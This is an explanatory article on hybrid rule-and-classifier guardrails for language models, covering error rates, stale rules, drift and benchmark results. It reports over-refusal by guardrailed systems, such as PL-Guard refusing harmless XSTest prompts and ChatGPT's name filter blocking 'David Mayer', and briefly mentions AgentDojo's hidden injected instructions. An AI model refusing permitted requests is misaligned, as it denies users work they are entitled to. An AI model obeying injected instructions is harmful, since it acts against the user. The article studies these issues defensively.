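# Limits of neuro-symbolic guardrails: brittle rules, classifier drift and the cost of upkeep

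## What a hybrid guardrail is and how it reaches a decision

A guardrail is software that checks what an AI system reads, writes or does, and can stop or change it before it causes harm. Companies put guardrails around large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, because training alone does not make a model follow a company's rules every time. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. In the paper's example, if a user's message concerns child exploitation, the guardrail may keep it from reaching the model or make the reply harmless.

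A *hybrid guardrail* combines written rules with at least one trained classifier or judge model. Researchers also call it *neuro-symbolic* because it combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic rules and logic, which a person can read. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the AI application and is responsible for its guardrail. The *policy* is the deployer's plain-language statement of what the application may and may not do.

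The running example is an online shop whose assistant answers customers and can issue refunds. The shop's policy requires approval for refunds above $50, a constraint that *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives as typical of commercial software. The policy also forbids the assistant to help anyone cause harm. Although the two rules are written in a similar way, a guardrail has to handle them quite differently.

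### Where the check sits

An input check examines the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output check examines the model's reply before it reaches the user. If the model can use tools (other software, such as a payment system or a database), a tool-call check examines the instruction the model sends to the tool and the result. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, also lists checks on the documents an application retrieves for the model and on the course of a conversation over several turns. Input and output checks are the most common.

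The information a check can use depends on where it runs. A customer's message is free text, and customers can word the same request in many ways. A tool call has named fields, so if the assistant tries to refund $80, the number 80 appears in a field named something like "amount", and a program can compare it with 50 without interpreting anything. A program can't check for harm this way because no field records whether something is harmful.

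### What rules and classifiers contribute

A *rule* is an explicit condition, written as a pattern, code or logic, that always gives the same result for the same input. Comparing the refund with $50 is a rule, and so is a pattern that matches e-mail addresses. A *classifier* is a trained model that scores or labels an item, for example as safe or unsafe. It may be a small network built only for this task, or a general language model prompted to judge the item, which is usually called a judge model. The *threshold* is the score above which the guardrail acts.

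Hong and colleagues describe classifiers as inductive and rules as deductive. A classifier generalises from examples to new cases, so it can make violations rarer but cannot guarantee that none occur. A rule can guarantee this for the cases it covers. If the refund rule checks every call to the payment system, no refund above $50 goes through without approval, whatever a customer has persuaded the model to do. But a rule covers only what its author wrote down. A simple pattern for e-mail addresses matches "john@example.com" and misses "john at example dot com". A classifier may well catch both, but it may also flag a message that merely mentions e-mail.

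Two rates measure the guardrail's errors. The *missed-harm rate*, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through. The *over-blocking rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Suppose 1,000 messages reach the shop in a day and 20 of them are harmful. The guardrail blocks 15 of the 20 harmful messages and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its missed-harm rate is 5 in 20, or 25%, and its over-blocking rate is 49 in 980, or 5%. Yet about three quarters of the 64 messages it blocks are harmless, because harmless messages are so much more common. If the shop raises the threshold, the guardrail blocks fewer harmless messages but lets more harmful ones through.

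A *predicate* is a yes-or-no statement that a rule uses, such as "the amount exceeds $50" or "the request is harmful". *Grounding* is deciding, usually with a model, whether a predicate holds for a given text or action. Grounding the refund predicate means comparing two numbers. Harmfulness depends on meaning, so grounding it takes a model and a short description of the predicate, and the model's mistakes carry over to the rule's result. The rule still gives the same result for the same input, but that input is now the model's verdict, and no guarantee covers whether the verdict is correct. Hong and colleagues classify NeMo Guardrails as a neural guardrail, even though developers write rules in it, because judge models help run it.

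### Three ways of joining them

The simplest hybrid guardrail runs rules alongside a classifier and lets a hard rule override the classifier's verdict. In *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from the workflow software maker Temporal, a language model labels each user's post as safe, for review, or for blocking. Rules then check the post for e-mail addresses, phone numbers and banned words. In the sample run, the model labels a friendly product review as safe even though it contains an e-mail address. The rule changes the label to "block" and keeps the model's reasoning in the record.

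In that recipe a rule can only make the verdict stricter, so adding rules can't raise the missed-harm rate above the classifier's own or lower the over-blocking rate. For example, if a carelessly written pattern matches the shop's own support address, the guardrail blocks every customer who quotes it, however good the classifier is.

NeMo Guardrails is a larger example of loosely joined parts, which share no calculation and only pass finished results to one another. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *NeMo Guardrails* as a proxy between the user and the model. Developers write its rules in a small language called Colang, as "flows" that fix what the assistant does after a certain kind of message. When a message arrives, the toolkit finds the stored example messages closest to it in meaning and shows them to a language model, which writes a short label for the new message,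 such as "ask about politics". If a flow matches the label, the toolkit takes the next step from that flow, such as "inform cannot answer". If no flow matches, the language model makes up the next step. In either case, the language model then writes a reply to fit the step.

The ban on political talk therefore strictly controls only the step that follows the label. If a political question is labeled "small talk", the rule is not triggered.

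The toolkit also has moderation checks, in which a language model checks the user's message and then the reply. Rebedea and colleagues tested them on equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. With gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, the input and output checks together blocked close to 99% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the helpful ones. Without the checks, the model blocked 93% of the harmful prompts. These figures probably overstate how well the toolkit works, because the team picked the prompts with the highest harm scores in their source, which are likely to be among the easiest to recognise. The team advises against using the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

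Some hybrids combine the two parts more closely by applying logical rules to the classifier's scores. They treat each score as the probability that a predicate is true, and use the rules to compute the probability of a conclusion. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) uses weighted rules that link categories of harm. In the paper's example, these rules raise an unsafe prompt's score from 0.48 to 0.63.

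A guardrail can also translate the text itself into logic and leave the checking to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. Suppose the assistant writes, "I have refunded your $80, and it did not need approval." A language model turns this into two statements, that the amount is 80 and that approval is not required. The shop's rule, in logic, is that an amount above 50 implies that approval is required. The three cannot all be true, so the solver reports a contradiction and the guardrail withholds the reply. Amazon sells a service of this kind. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the solver's step is mathematically sound, but the translation relies on language models and may contain errors.

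For a maintainer, the arrangements differ most in what is left to inspect after a wrong decision. An override leaves two verdicts and the name of the rule that fired. Logic over scores leaves a number for every predicate, so the maintainer can see which one was off. A translation leaves a set of statements to compare with the original sentence, which requires someone who can read them.

### A decision worked through

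A rule might mark a reply as unsafe if two predicates, "the request is harmful" and "the reply gives instructions", both hold. When a customer makes a questionable request, the *host model* (the model the guardrail protects) drafts a reply, and a judge model reads the request and the reply.

The judge receives a description of each predicate and the question of whether it is true. The guardrail can then compute a score, *t* / (*t* + *f*), without waiting for a written answer, where *t* and *f* are the probabilities that the judge assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word. Chatterji and colleagues compute the score this way. If the probability is 0.40 for "True" and 0.10 for "False", the score is 0.8.

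Let the judge give 0.8 for the harmful request and 0.7 for the instructions. If the guardrail treats the two as independent, the probability that both hold is their product:

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The threshold is 0.5. Since 0.56 lies above it, the guardrail blocks the reply.

The assumption of independence makes very little difference in this case. However the predicates are related, the probability that both hold is between 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5 and 0.7, the smaller of the two scores, so the reply would pass only at the very bottom of that range. If the first score drops to 0.7, the assumption matters more. The product is then 0.49 and the reply passes, although the probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, and two thirds of that range is above the 0.5 threshold. Independence is also doubtful here because one judge produced both scores from the same text. If it misread the topic, both scores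 are probably wrong in the same direction, which makes the product too low.

The designer could instead have rounded each score to yes or no before applying the rule. That design blocks both the reply scored 0.8 and 0.7 and the reply scored 0.7 and 0.7. The earlier design did not block the second reply, even though it used the same rule, judge and threshold.

Multiplying probabilities also weakens long rules. Three conditions at 0.8 each give 0.51, and four give 0.41. Adding a fourth condition to make a rule more precise therefore switches it off for such cases, even though each condition is quite likely to hold. Alternative rules instead raise the combined probability. If either of two rules is enough for a block and each reaches only 0.3, the combined probability under independence is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, and the guardrail blocks on two weak suspicions. Chatterji and colleagues avoid this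 by acting on the strongest single rule.

All of this assumes that the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, but when the judge gives a score of 0.8, it might be right in only 60% of such cases. *Recalibration* corrects this by changing how the guardrail interprets a classifier's scores, without changing the classifier. If the guardrail treated the 0.8 as 0.6, the product would fall to 0.42 and the reply would pass. To find out how often the judge is right, the deployer needs an *audit*, in which people, or a judge model that the deployer has reason to trust, label a sample of traffic and the deployer counts the errors.

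### The argument for neuro-symbolic guardrails

Much of the discussion of neuro-symbolic guardrails goes back to *Position* (2024), a position paper that Dong and colleagues first posted in February 2024 and published that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They examined three open-source products: NeMo Guardrails, Llama Guard and Guardrails AI. Llama Guard is a classifier from Meta that sorts messages into categories the user chooses. Guardrails AI checks the structure and type of a model's output against a written specification and can use classifiers to check for problems such as toxicity.

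Dong and colleagues judged that all three products join the learned and symbolic parts in the simplest, loosely coupled way. They objected that each rule applies independently, so it is unclear what happens when rules conflict. Conflicts are common. For example, a crime-prevention service needs words like "guns", which a general rule might treat as a sign of harm. Dong and colleagues also found it unclear whether the products could adapt when meanings shift over time.

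They suggested that learned parts should handle the frequent cases, for which there is plenty of data, and symbolic parts the rare ones, with the two working together more closely than in existing products. They also wanted developers to build guardrails like safety-critical software, in ordered stages from specification to release. As models for this, they pointed to industrial standards for cars and aircraft, and to the V-model, which pairs each stage of development with its own tests. They wanted a team from several disciplines to work out the requirements, and they saw no valid justification for the popular method of setting a threshold on a toxicity score.

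The paper is an argument and contains no experiment comparing a hybrid guardrail with a classifier alone. Its division of labour is also open to question. The shop's refund limit applies to every refund, perhaps hundreds a day, and a rule is still the right tool for it because the guardrail can read the amount directly. But no rule exists for a rare attack that nobody foresaw. Hong and colleagues instead ask whether one can verify from the agent's actions that it has kept to a requirement, which seems a better test for deciding what to write as a rule. The proposal about process does not depend on the division of labour and matters more for upkeep.

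Dong and Mu repeated the argument with other co-authors in a survey, *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), and it also appears in *SoK* (2025), a review of privacy technology. Both describe the same three products as loosely coupled, in nearly the same words. This repetition is good evidence that the original paper was influential, but it doesn't add evidence that the paper is right.

### Which parts go out of date

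A *stale rule* is a rule that still runs but no longer matches the policy, software or language it was written for. If the shop raises its refund limit to $100 and nobody edits the code, the rule keeps enforcing the old limit. *Drift* is a change over time in the traffic, or in what counts as a violation, that makes a previously trained classifier less accurate. New slang for a forbidden product changes the traffic. If the shop forbids advice it used to allow, the definition of a violation changes, and the classifier immediately starts making errors because its training examples label that advice as allowed.

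A part can also go out of date because a neighbouring part has changed. In the worked example, if a new version of the judge returns 0.7 where the old one returned 0.8, a block becomes a pass, even though nobody has changed the rule or the threshold. The host model can change too. Dong and colleagues cite measurements in which ChatGPT's answers to sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140 between March and June 2023, so an output check tuned on the March answers would have been checking much shorter text by June. Rebedea and colleagues found that the labels some language models produce vary so much in wording that the toolkit works better when it matches them by similarity than when it requires an exact match. A deployer who swaps the model may therefore find that messages no longer reach the flows meant for them.

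The guardrail's own software is another part. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, most configurations for version 0.21 of NeMo Guardrails still work under version 0.22, but some need rewriting. The table below lists the parts, with examples from the imaginary shop.

| Part | What makes it go out of date | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The deployer changes its business or its mind, or the law changes | The shop starts to sell kitchen knives, and its policy still forbids all talk of blades |
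| Rules | The policy, the software or the users' language changes, and nobody edits the rule | The refund limit rises to $100, and the code still compares the amount with 50 |
| Predicate descriptions | Users' wording or new kinds of harm move beyond what the description covers | The description of "harmful request" mentions weapons and drugs, and nothing about scams with cloned voices |
| Classifier | Drift in the traffic or in what counts as a violation | Customers adopt a new slang word for a forbidden product |
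| Threshold | A new classifier or judge distributes its scores differently, or one kind of error becomes more costly than before | A new judge returns 0.7 where the old one returned 0.8 |
| Host model | The supplier updates it or the deployer replaces it, and its replies change in length, style or readiness to refuse | The new model refuses in words that the output check does not recognise as a refusal |
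| Tools | The tool's owner renames a field, changes a unit or adds a function | The payment system starts to count in cents, and a refund of $3 arrives as 300 and needs approval |
| Guardrail software | A new version changes the format of configurations or the way it runs them | After an upgrade, part of the old configuration no longer loads |

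## Choosing which requirements to write as rules

Some rules are wrong from the start because the author left out a case or because no data field records the relevant fact. Engineers call such rules brittle. How brittle a rule is depends largely on the requirement behind it, and some requirements are better left to a classifier or a person.

### Why rules break

Rules that match keywords in free text fail most visibly. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. A report in the AI Incident Database traces this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output at certain names, in any context. OpenAI had apparently blocked another name, Brian Hood, because the chatbot had made false statements about him. But many people are called David Mayer, as Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* points out, and a filter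 that compares strings can't distinguish between them. OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within days, though several other names still produced an error, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

A keyword rule also misses whatever its list leaves out. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes such patterns as perfectly repeatable and nearly free to run, but unable to match anything they do not literally contain. If the shop blocks every message containing "kill", it refuses a customer who asks which spray kills moths but answers one who asks how to make a neighbour's dog ill. NVIDIA uses a blocklist of this kind for its Cosmos models, which generate video. The check reduces the words of a prompt to their dictionary forms and rejects the prompt if any of them is on the list (*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, 2025). NVIDIA treats it as a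 first line of defence and adds a language model for prompts with more complex meanings.

The refund rule is much less brittle, because the customer's wording does not affect it. Still, the assistant could pay out $80 as two refunds of $40, and a rule that checks one call at a time would allow both. To prevent this, the rule needs the total already refunded on the order. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a guardrail for agents that use tools, makes the broader point that a well-formed call is not enough, because whether an agent may issue a refund can depend on the company's records, earlier actions and what the user has already seen.

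A rule can get exceptions wrong even when every field it needs is available. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a tool that turns a written policy into rules on tool calls, and tested it on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The benchmark's airline does not let passengers modify basic economy flights, but it does let them change cabin. The rule blocked every call to the flight-update tool for a basic economy ticket, and cabin changes go through the same tool. In a sample of refusals that the team examined, all 15 under this rule blocked attempts to change only the cabin, and at least four of those refusals were wrong. The team had also written a separate set of rules by hand as a check, but it contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based guardrail for tools, warns that executable rules do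 not prove that a policy is complete, and that one missing exception can still produce a wrong decision.

Other requirements contain no test that a rule could apply. "Do not share private information" does not define "private", and people who build tests for this requirement disagree about what it means. Hong and colleagues found one benchmark in which an agent should always ask before sharing private information, and another in which it should judge whether the social setting is suitable. In a third, the agent should refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a sales lead is qualified in one task, but answer a nearly identical question in another.

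Even a requirement that sounds exact can have two readings. In τ²-bench, the agent must get the customer's confirmation before it changes a booking. Yu and colleagues found that the unguarded airline agent broke this policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed something if each change needs its own "yes", but in 36.8% if one "yes" covers everything the agent has just announced. The rule's writer must pick one reading, and the policy may not specify which.

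### How much of a policy rules can enforce

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to count how many requirements are suited to being written as rules. They first searched for benchmarks published between January 2022 and March 2026 that test the safety or security of tool-using agents. The search returned 553 papers, which they filtered partly with a language model and partly by hand, leaving 80 benchmarks.

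Of these, 49 (61%) gave the agent no safety or security requirement. In one, the agent is supposed to refuse to help forge a passport, but its instructions don't put safety before obedience. Another 19 (24%) stated only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the key word. So 85% of the benchmarks contained no requirement that anyone could verify from the agent's actions. Only seven had one, and the team could not classify the remaining five. These figures describe what researchers choose to test, and companies may or may not write more precise policies for their own software.

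Hong and colleagues then sorted by hand every requirement in three benchmarks: τ²-bench, CAR-bench (for a voice assistant in a car) and MedAgentBench (for a medical records assistant). MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the team generated one with language models. They counted a requirement as enforceable if at least one of six mechanisms could enforce it. Four are simple: checking the arguments of a tool call, restricting the format of the model's output, asking the user for confirmation through a fixed dialogue, and replying from a template. The other two, controlling the order of actions and tracking where information flows, take more work.

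| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Simple mechanisms were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements, or 95%. Checking arguments alone covered 81% of them in τ²-bench, 65% in CAR-bench and 47% in MedAgentBench.

The 74% figure is an average across very different policies. In the two benchmarks that came with their own policies, rules could enforce 59 of 69 requirements, or 86%, while the low medical figure comes from a policy that no hospital has used. Even when a rule could enforce a requirement, the deployer's engineers may not know enough to write it. The team could not write the rules for ten of the 34 medical requirements themselves because they lacked medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

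The 33 requirements that cannot be written as rules fall into four groups. Some concern tone, for example that a medical assistant stay neutral. Some forbid the agent to make things up. Others set a procedure, such as collecting the customer's details before the trip details. The rest need common sense. For example, an airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and applying this requires judging what counts as asking.

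A deployer can sometimes reword such a requirement so that a rule can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". The agent could then never offer money unprompted, but the rule would be as brittle as any other keyword rule, because a customer who writes "I want to be reimbursed" would get nothing. A button labelled "request compensation" would work better, because pressing it creates a field that a rule can check.

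### Violations and task success

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the rules, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both versions had the full policy in their instructions, and a language model played the user. A task counted as a violation if at least one rule fired, or would have fired, during it.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, without rules | Task success without rules | Task success with rules |
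|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with users who try to cause violations, GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

In the original version of MedAgentBench, where the agent writes its own web requests instead of using prepared tools, violation rates were higher still, at 39% with ordinary users and 78% with hostile ones. With rules, the rate was zero everywhere. Task success did not fall in any comparison. The gains on CAR-bench and on MedAgentBench with prepared tools were statistically significant, but the two on τ²-bench were not. Hong and colleagues attribute these results to the error message a blocked agent receives, which gives the reason for the block, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing the task wrongly.

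The violation rates are zero by construction, because the team defined a violation as a call that one of its own rules would reject, and the rules reject all such calls. The rate would still be zero if a rule misstated the policy, as the basic economy rule did. CAR-bench's own compliance score, which rose from 0.83 to 0.97, is somewhat better evidence because it does not depend on the team's rules, though it relies partly on a judge model.

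Yu and colleagues avoided the circularity by counting violations with a different set of rules from the one they enforced. The violation rate among calls that changed something fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in τ²-bench's airline domain and from 30.8% to 6.9% in its retail domain. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that the tool had never turned into rules. All three authors work for the company that developed the tool, and the basic economy mistake shows that a second set of rules can share the errors of the first. The result is still more informative than a count based on the enforced rules, which would be zero by design.

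Their figures also help explain when rules improve task success. The airline agent completed 39.2% of its tasks without rules and 47.6% with them. That difference could be chance, but the share of tasks it would complete two, three or four times in a row rose significantly. τ²-bench compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct one, so an agent that makes a forbidden cancellation usually fails the task as well. When a rule blocks the cancellation, the agent gets another chance to complete the task. In retail, success did not change significantly, going from 52.4% without rules to 50.2% with them. A retail order can be modified only once, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer correct the address, with or without a guardrail.

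In other settings, rules can sharply reduce task success. Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. One of their banking rules allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. It stopped every payment to the attacker's account. It also stopped payment of a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill and the rule could not distinguish this from an attack. On AgentDojo, such rules lowered task success by up to 76 percentage points when no attack was under way. The finding that rules do not harm task success therefore applies to agents whose legitimate work looks different from the violations.

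### From narrow tasks to open conversation

All these agents have a narrow job and a short list of tools. Hong and colleagues found five benchmarks with verifiable requirements that apply to every task, and all five test agents of this kind. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such requirements. An airline's engineers can write down when the agent may use each tool, but nobody can do this for everything a person might say to a chatbot. In conversation, the harm is usually in the text itself, so there is no tool call to stop.

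The 74% therefore doesn't indicate how much of a chatbot's policy could be enforced with rules. It is also a share of requirements, not of traffic or damage. The shop might enforce nine of its ten requirements with rules, yet most of its serious incidents could still fall under the tenth, the ban on helping anyone cause harm.

PL-Guard, by Chatterji and colleagues, applies rules to open conversation. As in the earlier worked example, a judge model scores each predicate for the request and the drafted reply, and ProbLog applies the rules to those scores. The version used for the main test has eight rules for harmful help, such as giving steps in reply to a request about weapons, and five for needless refusals, such as refusing to answer someone who used a violent word figuratively.

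PL-Guard recommends refusing or rewriting if any rule for harmful help scores above 0.5. Otherwise, it recommends answering helpfully if a rule for needless refusal scores above 0.5, and keeping the draft if none does. The host model receives this recommendation but writes the final reply itself, so it can still fail to follow the recommendation.

Chatterji and colleagues tested this on XSTest, a set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. *Unsafe compliance* is the share of harmful prompts that get harmful help, and *over-refusal* is the share of harmless prompts that the final reply refuses or needlessly restricts. Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, wrote the replies and served as the judge. A separate model, Qwen, graded the results.

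| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12.3 |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 14.8 |
| Judge model | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.4 |

PL-Guard gave harmful help once and the judge model 12 times, but PL-Guard refused 36 harmless prompts and the judge 13. Whether 11 fewer harmful replies are worth 23 more refusals depends on the traffic. On the shop's day of 20 harmful and 980 harmless messages, the same rates would mean about one fewer harmful reply and 90 more refusals. This overstates the number of refusals, since few customers write messages as misleading as XSTest's harmless prompts. But if even a quarter of them occurred, the shop would refuse about 22 more harmless messages for each harmful reply avoided, compared with about two on the benchmark.

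The experiment does not show whether the logic produced the improvement. The judge model only answered "safe" or "unsafe", and nobody tested a stricter judge, which might also have caught more harm while causing more refusals. The results also depend on the evaluator. The judge model's unsafe compliance was 6.0% by Qwen's marks but 38.5% by a second, cruder evaluator that looked for phrases such as "I cannot". Chatterji and colleagues consider this keyword rule on free text too brittle to rely on and use Qwen's marks, which are themselves a model's judgments, as their main result.

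PL-Guard's clearer advantage is that a maintainer can trace an error. For the question "How do I blow up a balloon?", the host model drafted a refusal. The judge scored "the reply refuses" at 0.867 and "the context is benign" at 0.621, which together gave a score of about 0.54 for a needless refusal. This was above the threshold, so PL-Guard correctly recommended an answer.

In another prompt, the user asked how to obtain someone else's official record. The judge assigned a probability of only 0.060 to "the request is harmful" and 0.107 to "the reply gives harmful instructions", so the probability of harmful help was 0.006 and PL-Guard kept the draft. ProbLog had calculated correctly from poor inputs. Chatterji and colleagues propose new predicates for other people's records and for whether the user has authorization. They also acknowledge that the reply, which directed the user to the proper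 government office, was arguably safe and that the benchmark's label may be wrong.

### How many predicates to use

Chatterji and colleagues tested how much adding a predicate helps with an error like this. They wrote four versions of the policy, with help from a language model, and kept everything else the same.

| Predicates | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
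| 4 | 2.0% | 16.4% | 25.9 |
| 8 | 1.5% | 16.0% | 25.7 |
| 16 | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.4 |
| 24 | 0.5% | 14.4% | 32.5 |

As the number of predicates rose from 4 to 16, harmful replies fell from 4 to 1 and needless refusals from 41 to 36. Differences this small on a single benchmark could easily be chance, so they don't justify using 16 predicates in another guardrail. In the same experiment, adding eight more predicates made each check slower and improved neither error rate.

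More predicates also bring more chances of error. Suppose that a verdict depends on five predicates, that the judge grounds each correctly 95% of the time, and that its errors are independent. The probability that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If each predicate is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all the predicates in a 16-predicate rule are right is 0.44. PL-Guard is less exposed to this problem because each of its rules joins only two predicates, which would both be right about 90% of the time under the same assumptions. However, it acts on the strongest rule, so a single false alarm is enough to cause a refusal. If each of the eight rules for harmful help fired wrongly on 1% of harmless prompts, again independently, about 8% of harmless prompts would trigger at least one.

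Splitting a policy can still help because small questions are easier to answer. Mazza and Levi's SCOPE first gives a small model the whole policy as a single question. If the model cannot answer reliably, a stronger model rewrites the question or splits it into several predicates, and ordinary program code combines the answers. On four tasks, the weakest model tested was right 38% to 60% of the time with the whole policy and 78% to 87% of the time with the predicates. Weaker models ended up with more predicates. For the strongest of the three models, a single, better-worded question worked best on one task, raising accuracy from 87% to 93%. Mazza and Levi work for a company and tested their own method, but the pattern agrees with the arithmetic. Five questions that the model gets right 95% of the time each beat one question that it gets right 70% of the time. If a better model gets the single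 question right 90% of the time, the five questions need about 98% accuracy each to match it.

### Rule, classifier or person

A requirement is a good candidate for a rule if, before the action takes effect, a field contains the fact needed to check compliance. The model must be unable to alter the source of that field, and the rule's author must be able to list the exceptions. Yu and colleagues' guardrail takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so a false claim by the model that "the user has approved this transfer" does not count as evidence of approval. Rules are most valuable when a single violation would do serious harm, and may not be worth keeping up to date when violations would do little.

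A classifier is the better choice when the decision depends on meaning, when there is too much traffic for people to read, and when the deployer can accept a known error rate. It suits the ban on helping anyone cause harm and requirements about tone. Hong and colleagues recommend using rules wherever they are feasible and keeping classifiers and judge models for the critical requirements that remain. That is sound advice for tool calls, but in open conversation, following it can lead a deployer to write long keyword lists, which are feasible but work badly.

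Many requirements have one part that suits code and another that suits a model. One of Mazza and Levi's tasks is to check whether a support agent handed a customer over to a human exactly when the customer had raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. Recognising a reworded complaint requires a model, but code can count the complaints without error. The table below applies the criteria to the imaginary shop.

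| Requirement | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total refunds never exceed what the customer paid | Rule | Both totals are in the shop's records |
| Refunds above $50 need approval | Rule, then a person | The amount is in a field, but approving the refund takes judgement |
| Refund damaged goods within 30 days | Rule and classifier | The date is in a field, and the damage is described in free text |
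| Do not help anyone cause harm | Classifier | Harm depends on meaning, and every message needs a check |
| Close accounts used for fraud | Person | Cases are rare, the evidence varies and a mistake is costly |

People should also handle requirements that competent readers interpret differently, at least until someone has clarified the policy. Yu and colleagues compared their checking rules with a strong judge model on 160 calls, and the results matched only about half the time. When they gave the judge only the clauses that the rules covered, 43 of the 77 disagreements came from different readings of the confirmation requirement, mostly over how many changes one "yes" may cover. The airline has to settle that question itself, because neither a better classifier nor a more careful rule can. It can find unclear requirements with little effort before anyone writes code by asking two employees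 to apply the policy to the same few dozen cases.

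## Turning a written policy into rules that can be tested

Once a deployer has settled what a policy means, someone has to translate it into rules and check the translation. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, the service that passes translated text to a solver, also uses language models to write the rules. It is part of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for building applications on language models. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Amazon, described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The same team published a revised version at a conference the next year (An, Bayless and colleagues, 2026).

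### From the document to the rules

The deployer uploads a policy document, and the software splits it into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that logic can express and writes them as variables and rules. Each variable has a name, a type and a plain-language description. Amazon's usual example is a staff handbook, with the variables `isFullTime` (true or false), `tenureMonths` (a whole number) and `eligibleForParentalLeave` (true or false). A rule connects them:

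`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The arrow stands for "if … then", so the rule means that if an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, the employee is eligible for parental leave. When the model writes malformed logic, the software sends back the error and the model tries again. Finally, the software joins the passages and merges variables that are close in meaning.

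An and colleagues turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, far more than most companies could review carefully. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends starting with one section of the document, because 10 well-tested rules are more useful than 100 untested ones. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a fidelity report scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document, and links each rule to the statements behind it. People who don't read logic can view the rules in structured English. The software produces the English from templates, so a language model can't add errors at this stage.

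### From an answer to a verdict

When the assistant answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises (the facts it mentions) and a claim. For example, "You qualify for parental leave since you've worked here for 18 months" becomes the premise `tenureMonths = 18` and the claim `eligibleForParentalLeave`. The solver then checks whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, all three must agree. If they don't, the service returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS and shows two competing versions. If the policy has no variables for what the text is about, it returns NO_TRANSLATIONS.

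The solver then compares the claim with the rules. The examples in this table assume that a second rule, the refusal rule, denies leave to everyone who does not meet the conditions.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules and premises imply the claim | A full-time employee with 18 months' service hears that she qualifies |
| INVALID | The rules and premises imply that the claim is false | A full-time employee with 3 months' service hears that she qualifies |
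| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false | An employee with 18 months' service hears that she qualifies, but nobody has mentioned whether she is full-time |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules | An employee describes himself as both full-time and part-time |

The solver is most useful when several conditions interact. In an example by An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough. The visit costs $35.75 with the ordinary senior discount, but just under $35.34 if the visitor buys credits at a reduced price, even though using credits lowers the discount. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, classified the chatbot's answer as correct. The solver returned SATISFIABLE, with one case in which the visitor gets in and one in which the visitor does not.

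A VALID verdict covers only what the variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the statement may pass. A reply can also follow from the rules and still mislead, as Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*. If a shop owes a customer a refund, "You are entitled to a refund or a replacement" follows logically, but most customers would think they could choose. Chan and colleagues propose using a language model to check the solver's conclusions for such implications.

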